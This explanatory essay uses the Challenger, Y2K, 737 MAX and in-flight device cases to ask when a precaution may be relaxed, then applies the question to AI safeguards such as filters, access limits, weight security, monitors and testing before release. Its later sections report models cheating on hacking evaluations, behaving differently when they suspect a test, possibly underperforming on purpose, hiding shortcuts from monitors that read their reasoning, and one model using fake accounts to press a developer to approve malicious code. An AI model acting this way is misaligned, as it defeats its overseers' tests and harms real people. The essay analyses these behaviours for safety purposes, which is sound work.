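Some people would ignore the probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule statisticians call minimax. Jeffrey called it "an unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general policy, though he accepted that it might sometimes be wise and regretted that nobody had worked out when. Minimax is easiest to defend when the precaution requires little sacrifice and only one of the options could end in extinction. If both could, minimax does not help, because the worst outcomes are equally bad.

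Officials can often make progress without agreeing on a single probability. They can work out the probability at which their decision would change, then check whether the disputed estimates fall on the same side of it. For flu research, the estimates fall on opposite sides. If a laboratory's work saved ten lives a year, the benefit would far outweigh the risk on Fouchier's figures, which imply at most 0.04 expected deaths a year even if the pandemic killed 1.4 billion people. Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply at least 200 expected deaths a year, which would make the work far too dangerous. Better data on laboratory infections would be very valuable in this case because they could change the decision.

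For a risk of extinction, useful evidence has to come from studying how the harm could happen and from tests that could not cause it, as when the polyoma researchers used a mouse virus instead of a human one. Requiring several independent lines of such evidence is very strict, but a safe technology could eventually meet that standard, while it could not meet a demand for certainty.

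## How does relaxing a precaution go wrong?

Organisations with demanding safety standards have relaxed precautions while the danger was still real, sometimes without deciding to. NASA did this before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. An organisation can also keep a precaution it no longer needs without deciding to, because a rule stays in force until somebody removes it.

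### Warning signs that became acceptable

Each of the Shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel cases, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. Engineers expected hot gas would never touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, reacted to such damage by raising the amount they considered acceptable.

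By 1984 engineers had calculated that erosion of the O-rings in the space shuttle's boosters could reach 0.090 inches at most. A ring with 0.095 inches cut away had held in a laboratory test, so NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 a ring lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the maximum that a newer model predicted. NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it six times in a row. Five days before Challenger's last launch, NASA listed the problem as closed in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. Brian Russell of Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, told the commission investigating the accident that he had requested the closure because he was asked to.

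The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that after a damaged flight, the next one often came back with less damage or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the cause. When damage went beyond the expected limits, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually damage was so common that it looked like normal operation. NASA was also under pressure to keep to its launch schedule, much as AI companies are from competitors. Vaughan later worked for the board that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003. The board found the same pattern at NASA, which had grown used to pieces of foam hitting the vehicle.

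The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Challenger commission, compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next shot seem safer. Vaughan disagreed, writing in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that engineering analysis had convinced people it was safe to fly. She is probably right about what they believed, but a safe return was still poor evidence that flying was safe, as Feynman argued. If the engineers were sincere, telling them to be more careful would not have helped much, and they needed a standard that did not change with the results of earlier flights.

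### The flights that managers left out

The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended not flying with booster joints colder than 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for the launch was 26 to 29°F. Managers looked at the seven flights on which the O-rings in these joints had shown damage. The joint temperatures on those flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, which show no clear pattern. But every flight without damage was at 66°F or above.

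| Air pressure used to test the seals before launch | Damaged flights, joints at 63°F or below | Damaged flights, joints at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly 50 or 100 pounds per square inch (first nine flights) | No such flights | 1 of 8, with one flight's boosters lost at sea |
| 200 pounds per square inch (next 15 flights) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

The test pressure matters because high-pressure air could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings, letting hot gas reach them. All four cold flights came after NASA raised the pressure, which could also have caused their damage, but damage was still much more common on them than on warmer flights at the same pressure. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of the 15 flights at that pressure would all be among the six damaged ones was about 1 in 90.

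Challenger's joints were at 31°F, far colder than on any earlier flight. Statisticians later used data from those flights to estimate at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic joint failure at that temperature, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. NASA could have greatly reduced the risk by waiting for warmer weather.

Edward Tufte, an expert on the display of data, argued that the engineers could have stopped the launch with a single chart of damage against temperature. Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Roger Boisjoly, one of those engineers, replied that the engineers had asked for the temperatures of all the flights and never received them. The engineers were also worried specifically about gas blowing past a ring that had not sealed in time, rather than about damage in general. The gas had left thick black soot on the 53°F flight but only a little grey soot on the 75°F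 flight. Boisjoly had an interest in this defence, but it is a good one. It also shifts the criticism to NASA and Thiokol as organisations, neither of which had analysed the full record.

Robison and colleagues write that on the evening before the Challenger launch, the engineers seemed to have to prove that the launch would fail, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe. The Presidential Commission found that the people who approved the launch did not know the engineers still opposed it.

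The early sign of this failure is that people raise a limit after results exceed it. Relaxing a precaution can be justified, as when NIH lowered containment for E. coli K-12 after experiments that could have revealed a danger. NASA, by contrast, accepted more O-ring erosion even though erosion had just exceeded the maximum it had predicted. Reviewers could have caught this by comparing each flight with the original design, which allowed no erosion, instead of with the previous flight.

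### Success mistaken for a false alarm

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and might have confused 2000 with 1900. Estimates of worldwide spending to find and fix these faults range from about $200 billion to $500 billion. On 1 January 2000, very little went wrong. In a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers that year, 63 percent thought the problem had been mostly hype.

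The quiet New Year was not evidence that the Y2K danger was imaginary, because successful repairs would have had the same result. John Koskinen, the White House coordinator, took it as a sign that the repairs had worked, according to USInfo's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), but it was not evidence for that either, for the same reason. We can tell which explanation is right by looking at computers that nobody had repaired.

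In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist Quiggin (2004) compared countries' preparations for Y2K. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing, yet neither had serious failures. Quiggin also cited a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 35 percent of failures would come during 1999. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so he thought the best forecast of critical failures in 2000 was also zero. In his view, organisations should have repaired a few critical systems and fixed the others if they broke.

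Defenders of the repairs gave several explanations for the good results in countries that spent little:

- They depended less on computers. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations, found that spending was roughly proportional to a country's use of information technology.
- They started late, when repairs were cheaper. The cost of fixing a line of code had fallen from $1 or $2 in 1996 to a few cents, and earlier work had shown which equipment was safe.
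- Others did some of the work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* notes that software companies sent out repairs worldwide. Motorola paid for extra support for radio and paging networks in Italy, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.
- They found ways to cope. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) reported that many organisations abroad turned back their computer clocks, switched to manual operation or kept extra staff ready.

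Quiggin thought it absurd to explain Italy's results by a lack of computers. He also argued that if late starters could rely on other people's repairs, Australia could have done the same. That is a good argument against Australia spending so much, but it does not show that the world could have done without the repairs, since someone had to make them before others could rely on them.

The millennium bug faults were real. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international work on the problem, recalled in the Gulf Times that 10 percent of Visa card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999 and that a fault would have stopped Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that a hospital in Sheffield missed a fault in its Down's syndrome screening software for four months, during which 150 women received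 wrong results. Waiting for failures works when they are obvious, as when a ticket machine prints the wrong date, but not when a program's wrong answers look normal.

The fears about chips built into machinery were much less accurate. In early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail. By the end of the year, tests suggested that only 0.001 percent would, at least 2,000 times fewer. In September 1999 the Senate committee had also warned of breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. The committee later called the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". Repairing payment and record systems was probably worthwhile, but much of the wider search for faults probably was not.

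People make a mistake when they cite the absence of a disaster as evidence that a precaution was unnecessary, without mentioning any place that lacked it. Governments could have made this comparison properly for the Y2K computer bug in 2000, but neither the American nor the Australian government published a serious study of costs and benefits, and companies had no incentive to report failures. People who remember Y2K as a false alarm may refuse to pay for necessary repairs the next time experts warn of a hidden fault.

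### Letting a company check its own work

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it has long let some employees of aircraft makers approve work on its behalf. The FAA used to choose these employees, and they reported to it. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing chose and managed them. The safety rules stayed the same, but the people applying them depended more on the company whose planes they were assessing.

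Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing at first limited it to moving part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees and allowed the software to act at low speeds too. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change, and that key FAA engineers did not know about it. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

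Ending delegation would be expensive. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators after the second crash that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also know their own designs best, and flying became much safer during the decades when the FAA relied on them. The worse mistake was letting Boeing change a dangerous part of the design without the right people at the FAA finding out.

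There was a warning in 2016, when 39 percent of the Boeing employees who answered a survey about certification work done for the FAA said they felt undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve each employee who does this work. When the FAA let Boeing resume some final checks on newly built 737 MAX planes in September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors did them in alternate weeks, so the results could be compared. A regulator can also test itself by asking whether its own staff could explain the riskiest parts of a design without the company's help.

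### Borrowed evidence and lost powers

NASA and Thiokol had partly justified the Shuttle's joints by citing the record of the Titan rocket, which had flown more than 1,000 joints without a failure. But the Titan's insulation fitted tightly and kept most of the hot gas away from its O-rings, whereas the Shuttle's O-rings had only putty in front of them. Even if the two joints had been identical, the record would have been consistent, by the rule of three, with a failure rate of up to 0.3 percent per joint, or about 1.8 percent per flight for the six joints between the Shuttle's cases. Susan Wright accused officials of similarly stretching evidence about epidemics to cover other hazards of recombinant DNA. Reviewers can often find this error in advance by listing how the new case differs from the cases in the record.

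A mistake is harder to correct if the people who ran the precaution have gone. Vaughan describes how NASA moved oversight to contractors and cut its safety staff while flying more often. Its safety office could not run its own tests to challenge the engineers' conclusions. After the Challenger accident, NASA created a new safety office but did not give it the direct authority the investigating commission had recommended, and later budget decisions undermined other reforms.

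Officials can lose legal powers as well. A law signed on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the Lion Air crash, required the FAA to fully delegate agreed work to companies such as Boeing unless an inspection or investigation showed that safety required a limit. The FAA therefore had to find a problem before it could take back the checks that might have revealed one. Anyone relaxing a precaution can look for this danger by asking who would restore the precaution, under what law and how quickly.

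### How the device rule outlived its reason

Around 1960, researchers found that portable FM radios could interfere with aircraft navigation, and in 1966 the FAA restricted portable electronics on planes. Around 2010, passengers still had to switch off e-readers and music players for take-off and landing, although manufacturers had shielded newer planes against radio signals much stronger than those devices emit.

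An airline could allow a device if it determined that the device would not interfere, but this was hardly practical. Virgin America told the *New York Times* in 2012 that it would have to test each version of the iPad on a separate flight without passengers. A new version might be on sale before it finished testing. The airline would pay for the tests, while passengers would get most of the benefit. Nobody had a duty to find out whether the whole rule was still needed.

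Officials had little reason to reopen the question. If they relaxed the rule and a plane crashed, investigators would ask who had approved the change. If they kept it, nobody would hold them responsible for making millions of flights slightly duller. Quiggin saw the same imbalance in the year 2000 repairs, and later wrote in *Y2K* that sceptics who turned out to be right got "vindication, but no credit". A manager who argued against the repairs risked blame or a lawsuit if a system failed, while one who overspent risked almost nothing.

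Passengers had meanwhile been testing the rule by accident. In a 2013 survey, 30 percent said they had left a device on during a flight. Even if only one passenger in 20 forgot to turn a device off, everyone on a plane carrying 150 people would have complied on about one flight in 2,200. Yet investigators had never traced a US airliner crash to a passenger's device. Pilots reported 75 cases of suspected interference worldwide between 2003 and 2009, but engineers could rarely reproduce such effects. This record was good evidence that leaving a few devices on was safe, but weaker evidence that leaving on 150 at once would be.

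The rule's cost was small for each passenger but large in total. American airlines carried roughly 700 million passengers a year. If each would have paid a dollar to keep a device on, the rule cost them $700 million a year. The Transportation Department then valued a life at $9.1 million, so the rule would have had to prevent a crash killing 150 people about every two years to justify that cost. If passengers would have paid only ten cents, preventing one such crash about every 20 years would have been enough.

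In 2013 an FAA advisory committee recommended testing whether each type of plane could tolerate radio signals from devices in general, which was better than having airlines test every new product. The FAA accepted this in October, and Delta and JetBlue changed their rules within days. Crews could still order devices off during some landings in poor visibility. Passengers still had to stow heavy laptops, which could injure someone in a sudden stop, and a separate ban on mobile phone calls remained because it was meant to protect networks on the ground. The FAA was right to keep the parts of the rule that served other purposes.

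There had been signs that the rule was out of date. In 2011 the FAA had let American Airlines pilots use iPads in the cockpit throughout a flight. That exception should have prompted a review, even though it covered two tested tablets rather than a cabin full of untested ones. Many people had also broken the rule without causing any harm. It helped that the people affected flew often and included members of Congress, one of whom, Senator Claire McCaskill, pressed the FAA to act. Blood donors turned away by a rule, or patients waiting for a medicine, seldom have such influence.

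### Which errors can people reverse in time?

People can reverse a premature relaxation only if they get a warning before the serious harm and have enough time to respond. NASA had both, since more than four years passed between the first damaged O-ring and the loss of Challenger, and it could have stopped flying at any point. Stopping to fix the joints would have saved the crew, but it would have meant a long delay. After the accident, the Shuttle did not fly again with redesigned joints until September 1988.

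The first public warning about the 737 MAX was a crash. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying with new instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came 132 days after the first. Grounding the fleet after that protected later passengers, but the FAA could have done it months earlier.

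Some errors are discovered too late to correct. If an organisation skipped its year 2000 repairs, it was too late to prevent the resulting failures once the date had changed. The same problem arises with a slow disease such as vCJD, or a modified organism that spreads on its own. In these cases people have to find the mistake before they relax the precaution, by checking whether the evidence covers the new situation.

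Lost staff and expertise can be replaced, though slowly. A government can restore a budget in a year, but training experienced inspectors takes much longer, and until they are trained, the government is less likely to notice its other mistakes.

An overdue precaution is usually easy to remove once somebody decides to, as the airlines showed in 2013, but nobody can give back what people lost while it was in place. Airline passengers lost some reading time, but a patient can die waiting for a safe drug, and there may be no crash, inquiry or deadline to make anyone reconsider the rule.

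## What evidence would justify removing specific AI safeguards?

AI companies use several layers of safeguards. Filters block dangerous requests, identity checks limit who can use the riskiest models, and security staff guard the models against theft. People review the actions of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and testers look for dangerous abilities before release. A company that wants to loosen one of these safeguards can try to show that the model could do little harm without it, or that the other layers would still prevent the harm. Until 2026, companies could often argue that a model was too weak to do much harm, but that argument no longer works for hacking with the strongest models.

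### How a test can show that a model cannot do something

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do a specified dangerous task. Testers cannot let a model attack a real company, so the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which a model takes over by completing 32 steps.

A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it can't do the real task only if the test is easier than the task. The Last Ones is small and weakly defended, and it has no security staff trying to stop an intruder. A model that can't break into it is unlikely to break into a bank, but one that succeeds might still fail against the bank, so an easy test is better for ruling out a danger than for confirming one.

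Testers also need to show that the test is possible to pass. AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that no model could have solved it, so failing it was not evidence of inability. In the polyoma experiments, the faint positive result showed that a positive result was possible. AI testers can check this by having a human expert complete the task first.

A few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model cannot do a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten of its attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step task, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 26 percent. Even a model with a 5 percent success rate would fail ten times in a row 60 percent of the time, and someone who ran it 50 times would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success. Partial progress gives an earlier warning, and Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average.

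A model may also fail a test because the testers did not bring out its full ability. Their efforts to do this, such as giving the model good tools, clear instructions and enough computing time, are called elicitation. They may also switch off its safeguards. OpenAI describes how AISI disabled the programs that normally block hacking requests so that it could measure a model's underlying ability.

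Test results depend heavily on how much computing a model is allowed to use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites gains of up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, when testers let models process 100 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 10 million. A model's failure at the lower limit is therefore weak evidence that it would fail for a criminal who can pay for the higher one. Testers should spend at least as much on computing as a plausible attacker would.

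Evaluations can also overstate a model's capability, which can keep an unnecessary safeguard in place. A model that cheats looks more capable than it is, and AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Testers therefore have to read the records of what a model did as well as its score.

### What a safety case must contain

A test result becomes a reason to loosen a safeguard only through an argument about real use. A safety case sets out that argument, with its evidence, for a particular system in a particular setting. In 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive hacking ability, and in 2025 an example for safeguards against misuse. To justify loosening a safeguard, a safety case should cover:

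- the exact change, and the models and users it applies to;
- the level of risk that would remain, and why that is acceptable;
- the test results, including the bad ones;
- the assumptions that connect the tests to real harm;
- the findings that would make the company restore the safeguard, and how long the evidence remains valid.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose something similar for AI systems that judge people, such as job applicants. An institution would state its claim, its evidence and the limits of that evidence. It would also have to say what it will do if the justification fails, such as narrowing the system's use or reviewing past decisions. NASA had made no such commitment when it kept accepting more damage to the Shuttle's O-rings.

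### Negative results expire

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI then built harder networks. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the hardest of these, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It had stronger security and no deliberately planted weaknesses.

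| OpenAI model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved it in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved it in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI explained in its December 2026 account of the test that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not describe the public versions. The network also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

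These conditions make the successes weaker evidence that the models could break into a well-defended company. But the absence of defenders makes Sol's failure more convincing, because a model that cannot get in unopposed is unlikely to get past a security team. Sol's failure is almost no evidence about its successors, though. The results also depended on the budget. At least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost $168 or more, so testers who stopped at $100 would have missed at least half of the successes.

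A company can estimate how long a negative test result will stay valid. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months three months later. Suppose today's best model can handle tasks a quarter as long as the dangerous one. New models would close that gap in 16 months at the first rate and in about nine at the second. Newer models then beat the second estimate too, so a cautious company would retest every new model, regardless of how recently it ran the last test.

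Some tests still show limits to AI models' hacking ability. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the testing firm Irregular describes giving models real software and hardware to attack. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. This supports the narrow claim that these models can't yet break into the most difficult targets, which may not hold for the next model.

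### Models may know they are being tested

A behavioural test is useful only if the model would act the same way outside it. The most advanced models have become better at recognising tests, as cheema (2026) explains in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that this recognition affected what the model did. Awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

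A clean test result could be much weaker evidence of safety if the model can suspect it is being tested. Suppose testers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and their test catches such a model nine times out of ten when the model doesn't suspect a test. A clean result should lower their estimate to 2.4 percent. If the model behaved well whenever it suspected a test, and it suspected one 43 percent of the time, the estimate would fall only to 11 percent. If it suspected one 90 percent of the time, the estimate would fall only to 18.5 percent, making the test nearly worthless. These are worst cases, but testers cannot rule them out without measuring the effect, for example by running the same scenario with more and fewer signs that it is artificial.

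During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

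Bad behaviour in a test remains informative. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A company therefore cannot excuse such behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation, or rely on the model's own answers about what it would do.

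### Five safeguards and the evidence each one needs

| Safeguard | Claim that would justify loosening it | Best evidence now obtainable | What would defeat that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against help with biological weapons | Without them, the model would add very little to anyone's chance of making a weapon | Large trials that compare people with and without the unfiltered model | Too few participants, a newer model or better laboratory automation |
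| Restricted access to models with strong hacking ability | With wider access, the other safeguards would keep misuse below a stated level | Independent audits of identity checks, refusals and monitoring | A new method of misuse, or leaks that the audits did not cover |
| Protection of model weights against theft | A stolen copy would add little to what people can already download | Comparison with free models, with safeguards off in both | Later improvements to the stolen copy |
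| Human review of an agent's actions | Automatic monitoring catches what reviewers catch | Planted harmful actions that monitors and reviewers judge separately | Real misbehaviour that is harder to spot than the planted kind |
| Testing before release | The new model has no dangerous ability that its tested predecessor lacked | A short set of tests that predicted the full results for earlier models | A sudden jump in ability |

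### Filters against help with biological weapons

Written exams can no longer show that a model knows too little to be dangerous. Anterola and colleagues report that leading models score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology, while experts score about 22 percent. The case for loosening the filters now depends on whether people could use such knowledge to make a weapon.

Researchers test that directly in trials that give one group of people the model and another only the internet, then compare their work on a harmless task or a written plan. A 2024 RAND study found no statistically significant difference between the two groups' plans. In Anthropic's later trials, participants' scores on written laboratory procedures were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just under the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful.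 These trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the differences may be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues add that Opus 4.6 may have recognised the test and underperformed.

Such trials need to be much larger before a negative result is reassuring. Suppose 10 percent of people can complete a laboratory task without AI. If AI doubled that rate, researchers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase, and with 20 in each they would usually miss it.

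People who want looser filters can also argue that information is not the main obstacle. Making a weapon takes several steps, and their probabilities multiply, as they did for the feared recombinant DNA accidents. Anterola and colleagues observe that if the practical steps remain very unlikely to succeed, better information may not raise the overall chance of success much. This is true in absolute terms, but doubling the chance at any one step still doubles the overall chance. Even a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 matters when millions of lives could be lost. AI tools and laboratory robots are also making the practical steps easier.

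Anterola and colleagues could not set a numerical limit for biological risk. No existing test combines enough difficulty for current models, validation by outsiders, and coverage of the whole process. There are also almost no past attacks to check an estimate against. This evidence does not justify removing the filters for the strongest models.

Some evidence might justify narrowing a safeguard. A company should record how often its filters block ordinary biologists and doctors, because without that number nobody can tell whether a filter is too strict. It could then loosen the filter for verified laboratories, or for topics where a trial found no benefit to a would-be attacker. Another protection might also replace part of the filter. AISI found that leaving dangerous material out of the training data worked well for freely available protein models, though the protection may not last once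 others can modify the model.

### Restricted access to models with strong hacking ability

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because early tests could not rule this level out. OpenAI was right to do so without waiting for proof that the model had reached it, and AISI's later results supported the rating. Loosening access to such a model now requires evidence about the remaining safeguards.

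Anterola and colleagues calculate how good those safeguards would have to be. For each kind of attack, the expected harm in a year is

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × loss per success

One example is phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords. The calculation starts from 80 million attempts a year, of which 10 percent succeed, with a loss of $10,000 per success, or $80 billion a year. It then assumes that a model as capable as Mythos Preview, if open to everyone, would add 20 percent more attempts and that 12 percent of these additional attempts would succeed. The additional harm would be $19.2 billion (16 million × 0.12 × $10,000).

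Applying the same steps to ten kinds of attack gives a total of $67.9 billion a year. To estimate the harm under other kinds of access, the researchers multiply each part by an assumed level of exposure, with public access counting as 1. They also vary their estimate of $500 billion a year for the world's existing cybercrime losses.

| Who can use the model | Added harm if existing losses are $100 billion | If $500 billion | If $1 trillion |
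|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| The public, through the company | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Approved users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Company staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

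They compare these figures with $1 billion, a damage threshold from a Californian AI law. In the central case, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of public access to keep damage below that threshold. They acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law refers to a single incident and the table to a whole year. A fixed limit also leaves out the benefits of wider access, such as software flaws that defenders could find and repair, while the general rule for relaxing a precaution would count both damage and benefits.

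Nearly all the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, so it is worth changing them to see what happens:

- **Better defence.** The central figure assumes that AI does nothing to help defenders. If defenders used it to cancel all the additional low-skill crime, $18.25 billion would remain.
- **Existing criminals.** The calculation applies the higher success rates only to additional attacks. If criminals who are already active achieved the same rates, the total would rise to about $164 billion.
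- **The hacking test.** The estimate for attacks on large companies uses Mythos Preview's 6 successes in 10 attempts in a later run of The Last Ones. A model with none would still score $49.9 billion.
- **Approved users.** The table assumes that skilled criminals would keep 0.9 percent of their exposure under restricted access. At 4.7 percent, the total would pass $1 billion.

The third result is a problem for the calculation because about 73 percent of the harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other low-skill crime, which the hacking test does not affect. By these figures, no hacking test could justify public access, however badly a model did. But the public has long had access to models that failed The Last Ones, so researchers could check fraud statistics and insurance claims for the predicted $49.9 billion in losses. If losses rose by far less, the assumptions about low-skill crime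 are too high.

The conclusion that public access exceeds $1 billion holds under most of these changes. The conclusion that approved users are safe enough is less robust, but a company would rely on it to widen access.

Companies publish some relevant measurements. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol, so the share that got through fell about fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 percent. Reaching 1.5 percent of public exposure would take a 68-fold reduction from all safeguards together. The UK government reported that the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, but every system they tested remained vulnerable.

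Neither figure measures exposure, which also depends on how many criminals pass the identity checks, how often monitoring misses them and how much access leaks through stolen accounts or insiders. Anterola and colleagues add leaks separately, so if leaks alone amounted to 2 percent of public exposure, even perfect identity checks could not bring the total down to 1.5 percent.

### Protection of model weights

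Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's filters, monitoring or identity checks, and the company cannot get the copy back.

The figures above give a rough idea of how secure the weights need to be. If thieves stole a model that only company staff use and made it available to everyone, the added harm would rise from almost nothing to $135.8 billion a year. To keep the expected first-year harm below $1 billion, the chance of such a theft would have to stay below about 0.7 percent a year. By the rule of three, it would take about 400 years without a theft to show that the chance is this low. A company that wants cheaper security therefore has to hire skilled attackers to test the new arrangements, and their failure to break in is good evidence only if they are as capable as the expected thieves.

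The other route is to show that a stolen copy would do little harm. This requires comparing the model with free ones on the same dangerous tasks, with the same computing budget and no safeguards on either. The evidence also has to account for the better tools or extra computing time that other people could later give a stolen model. This is very hard to show for a company's newest model, but it may be easy for an old one that free models have overtaken on every dangerous task. In that case, relaxing expensive protection for the old model would be overdue.

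### Human review of an agent's actions

Requiring people to approve an AI agent's actions slows the agent down, and reviewers may stop reading carefully after hundreds of harmless requests. A low rejection rate doesn't show whether review is unnecessary, because the agent may be reliable or the reviewers may be careless. A company can find out by mixing harmful test actions into the real requests, blocking the test actions from taking effect, and recording whether the reviewers and an automatic monitor catch them.

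If the monitor caught all of 300 planted actions, the rule of three would put its miss rate below 1 percent. If the agents took a million actions a month, ten of them harmful, the monitor would miss at most about one harmful action a year. That might justify ending human review of actions that staff can undo, such as edits to a draft, but not of payments or deletions of important data. If the human reviewers caught few of the planted actions, their review would not be working and the company would need to replace it.

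Monitors often read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but training can make that text misleading. Suppose a company penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it may only learn to stop mentioning them. Anyone who counted only the mentions would see an improvement either way, but in the second case the monitor would have less evidence of the shortcuts the model still takes.

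A company should therefore judge its monitor by what agents did, using records that training could not have influenced, and it has to repeat the test for each new model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. This is a poor time to replace human review of high-stakes actions with monitoring alone.

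### Testing before release

Fully testing every small update would be expensive and delay useful improvements. A company could justify running fewer tests by showing that a new version is equivalent to one it has already tested. As with gene-edited crops, the comparison has to cover the features that could cause harm. A similar name or a short interval between versions does not establish that they are equivalent.

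The company can check the shorter tests against its own history. If the tests had flagged every past version in which full testing found a new danger, they would probably do so again for similar updates. They would be much less reliable for a model trained in a new way, and a jump like the one from Sol to Astra would probably not resemble any past update. AISI has released a tool that reduces testing more safely by stopping repeats of a test once the result is precise enough and continuing where the uncertainty is high.

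Testing has its own risks, as the attack on the software developer showed. These risks are a reason to isolate tests better, but a weak reason to test less, because evidence for loosening the other four safeguards comes largely from tests. A company that stopped testing could not find out whether its filters or access rules had become unnecessary or were too weak.

### Do freely available models make a safeguard pointless?

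Restricting a model prevents little harm if anyone can download another that is just as dangerous. Showing that two models are equally dangerous requires comparing them on the specific dangerous task, since a downloadable model can match a restricted one at ordinary programming and still be much worse at breaking into networks.

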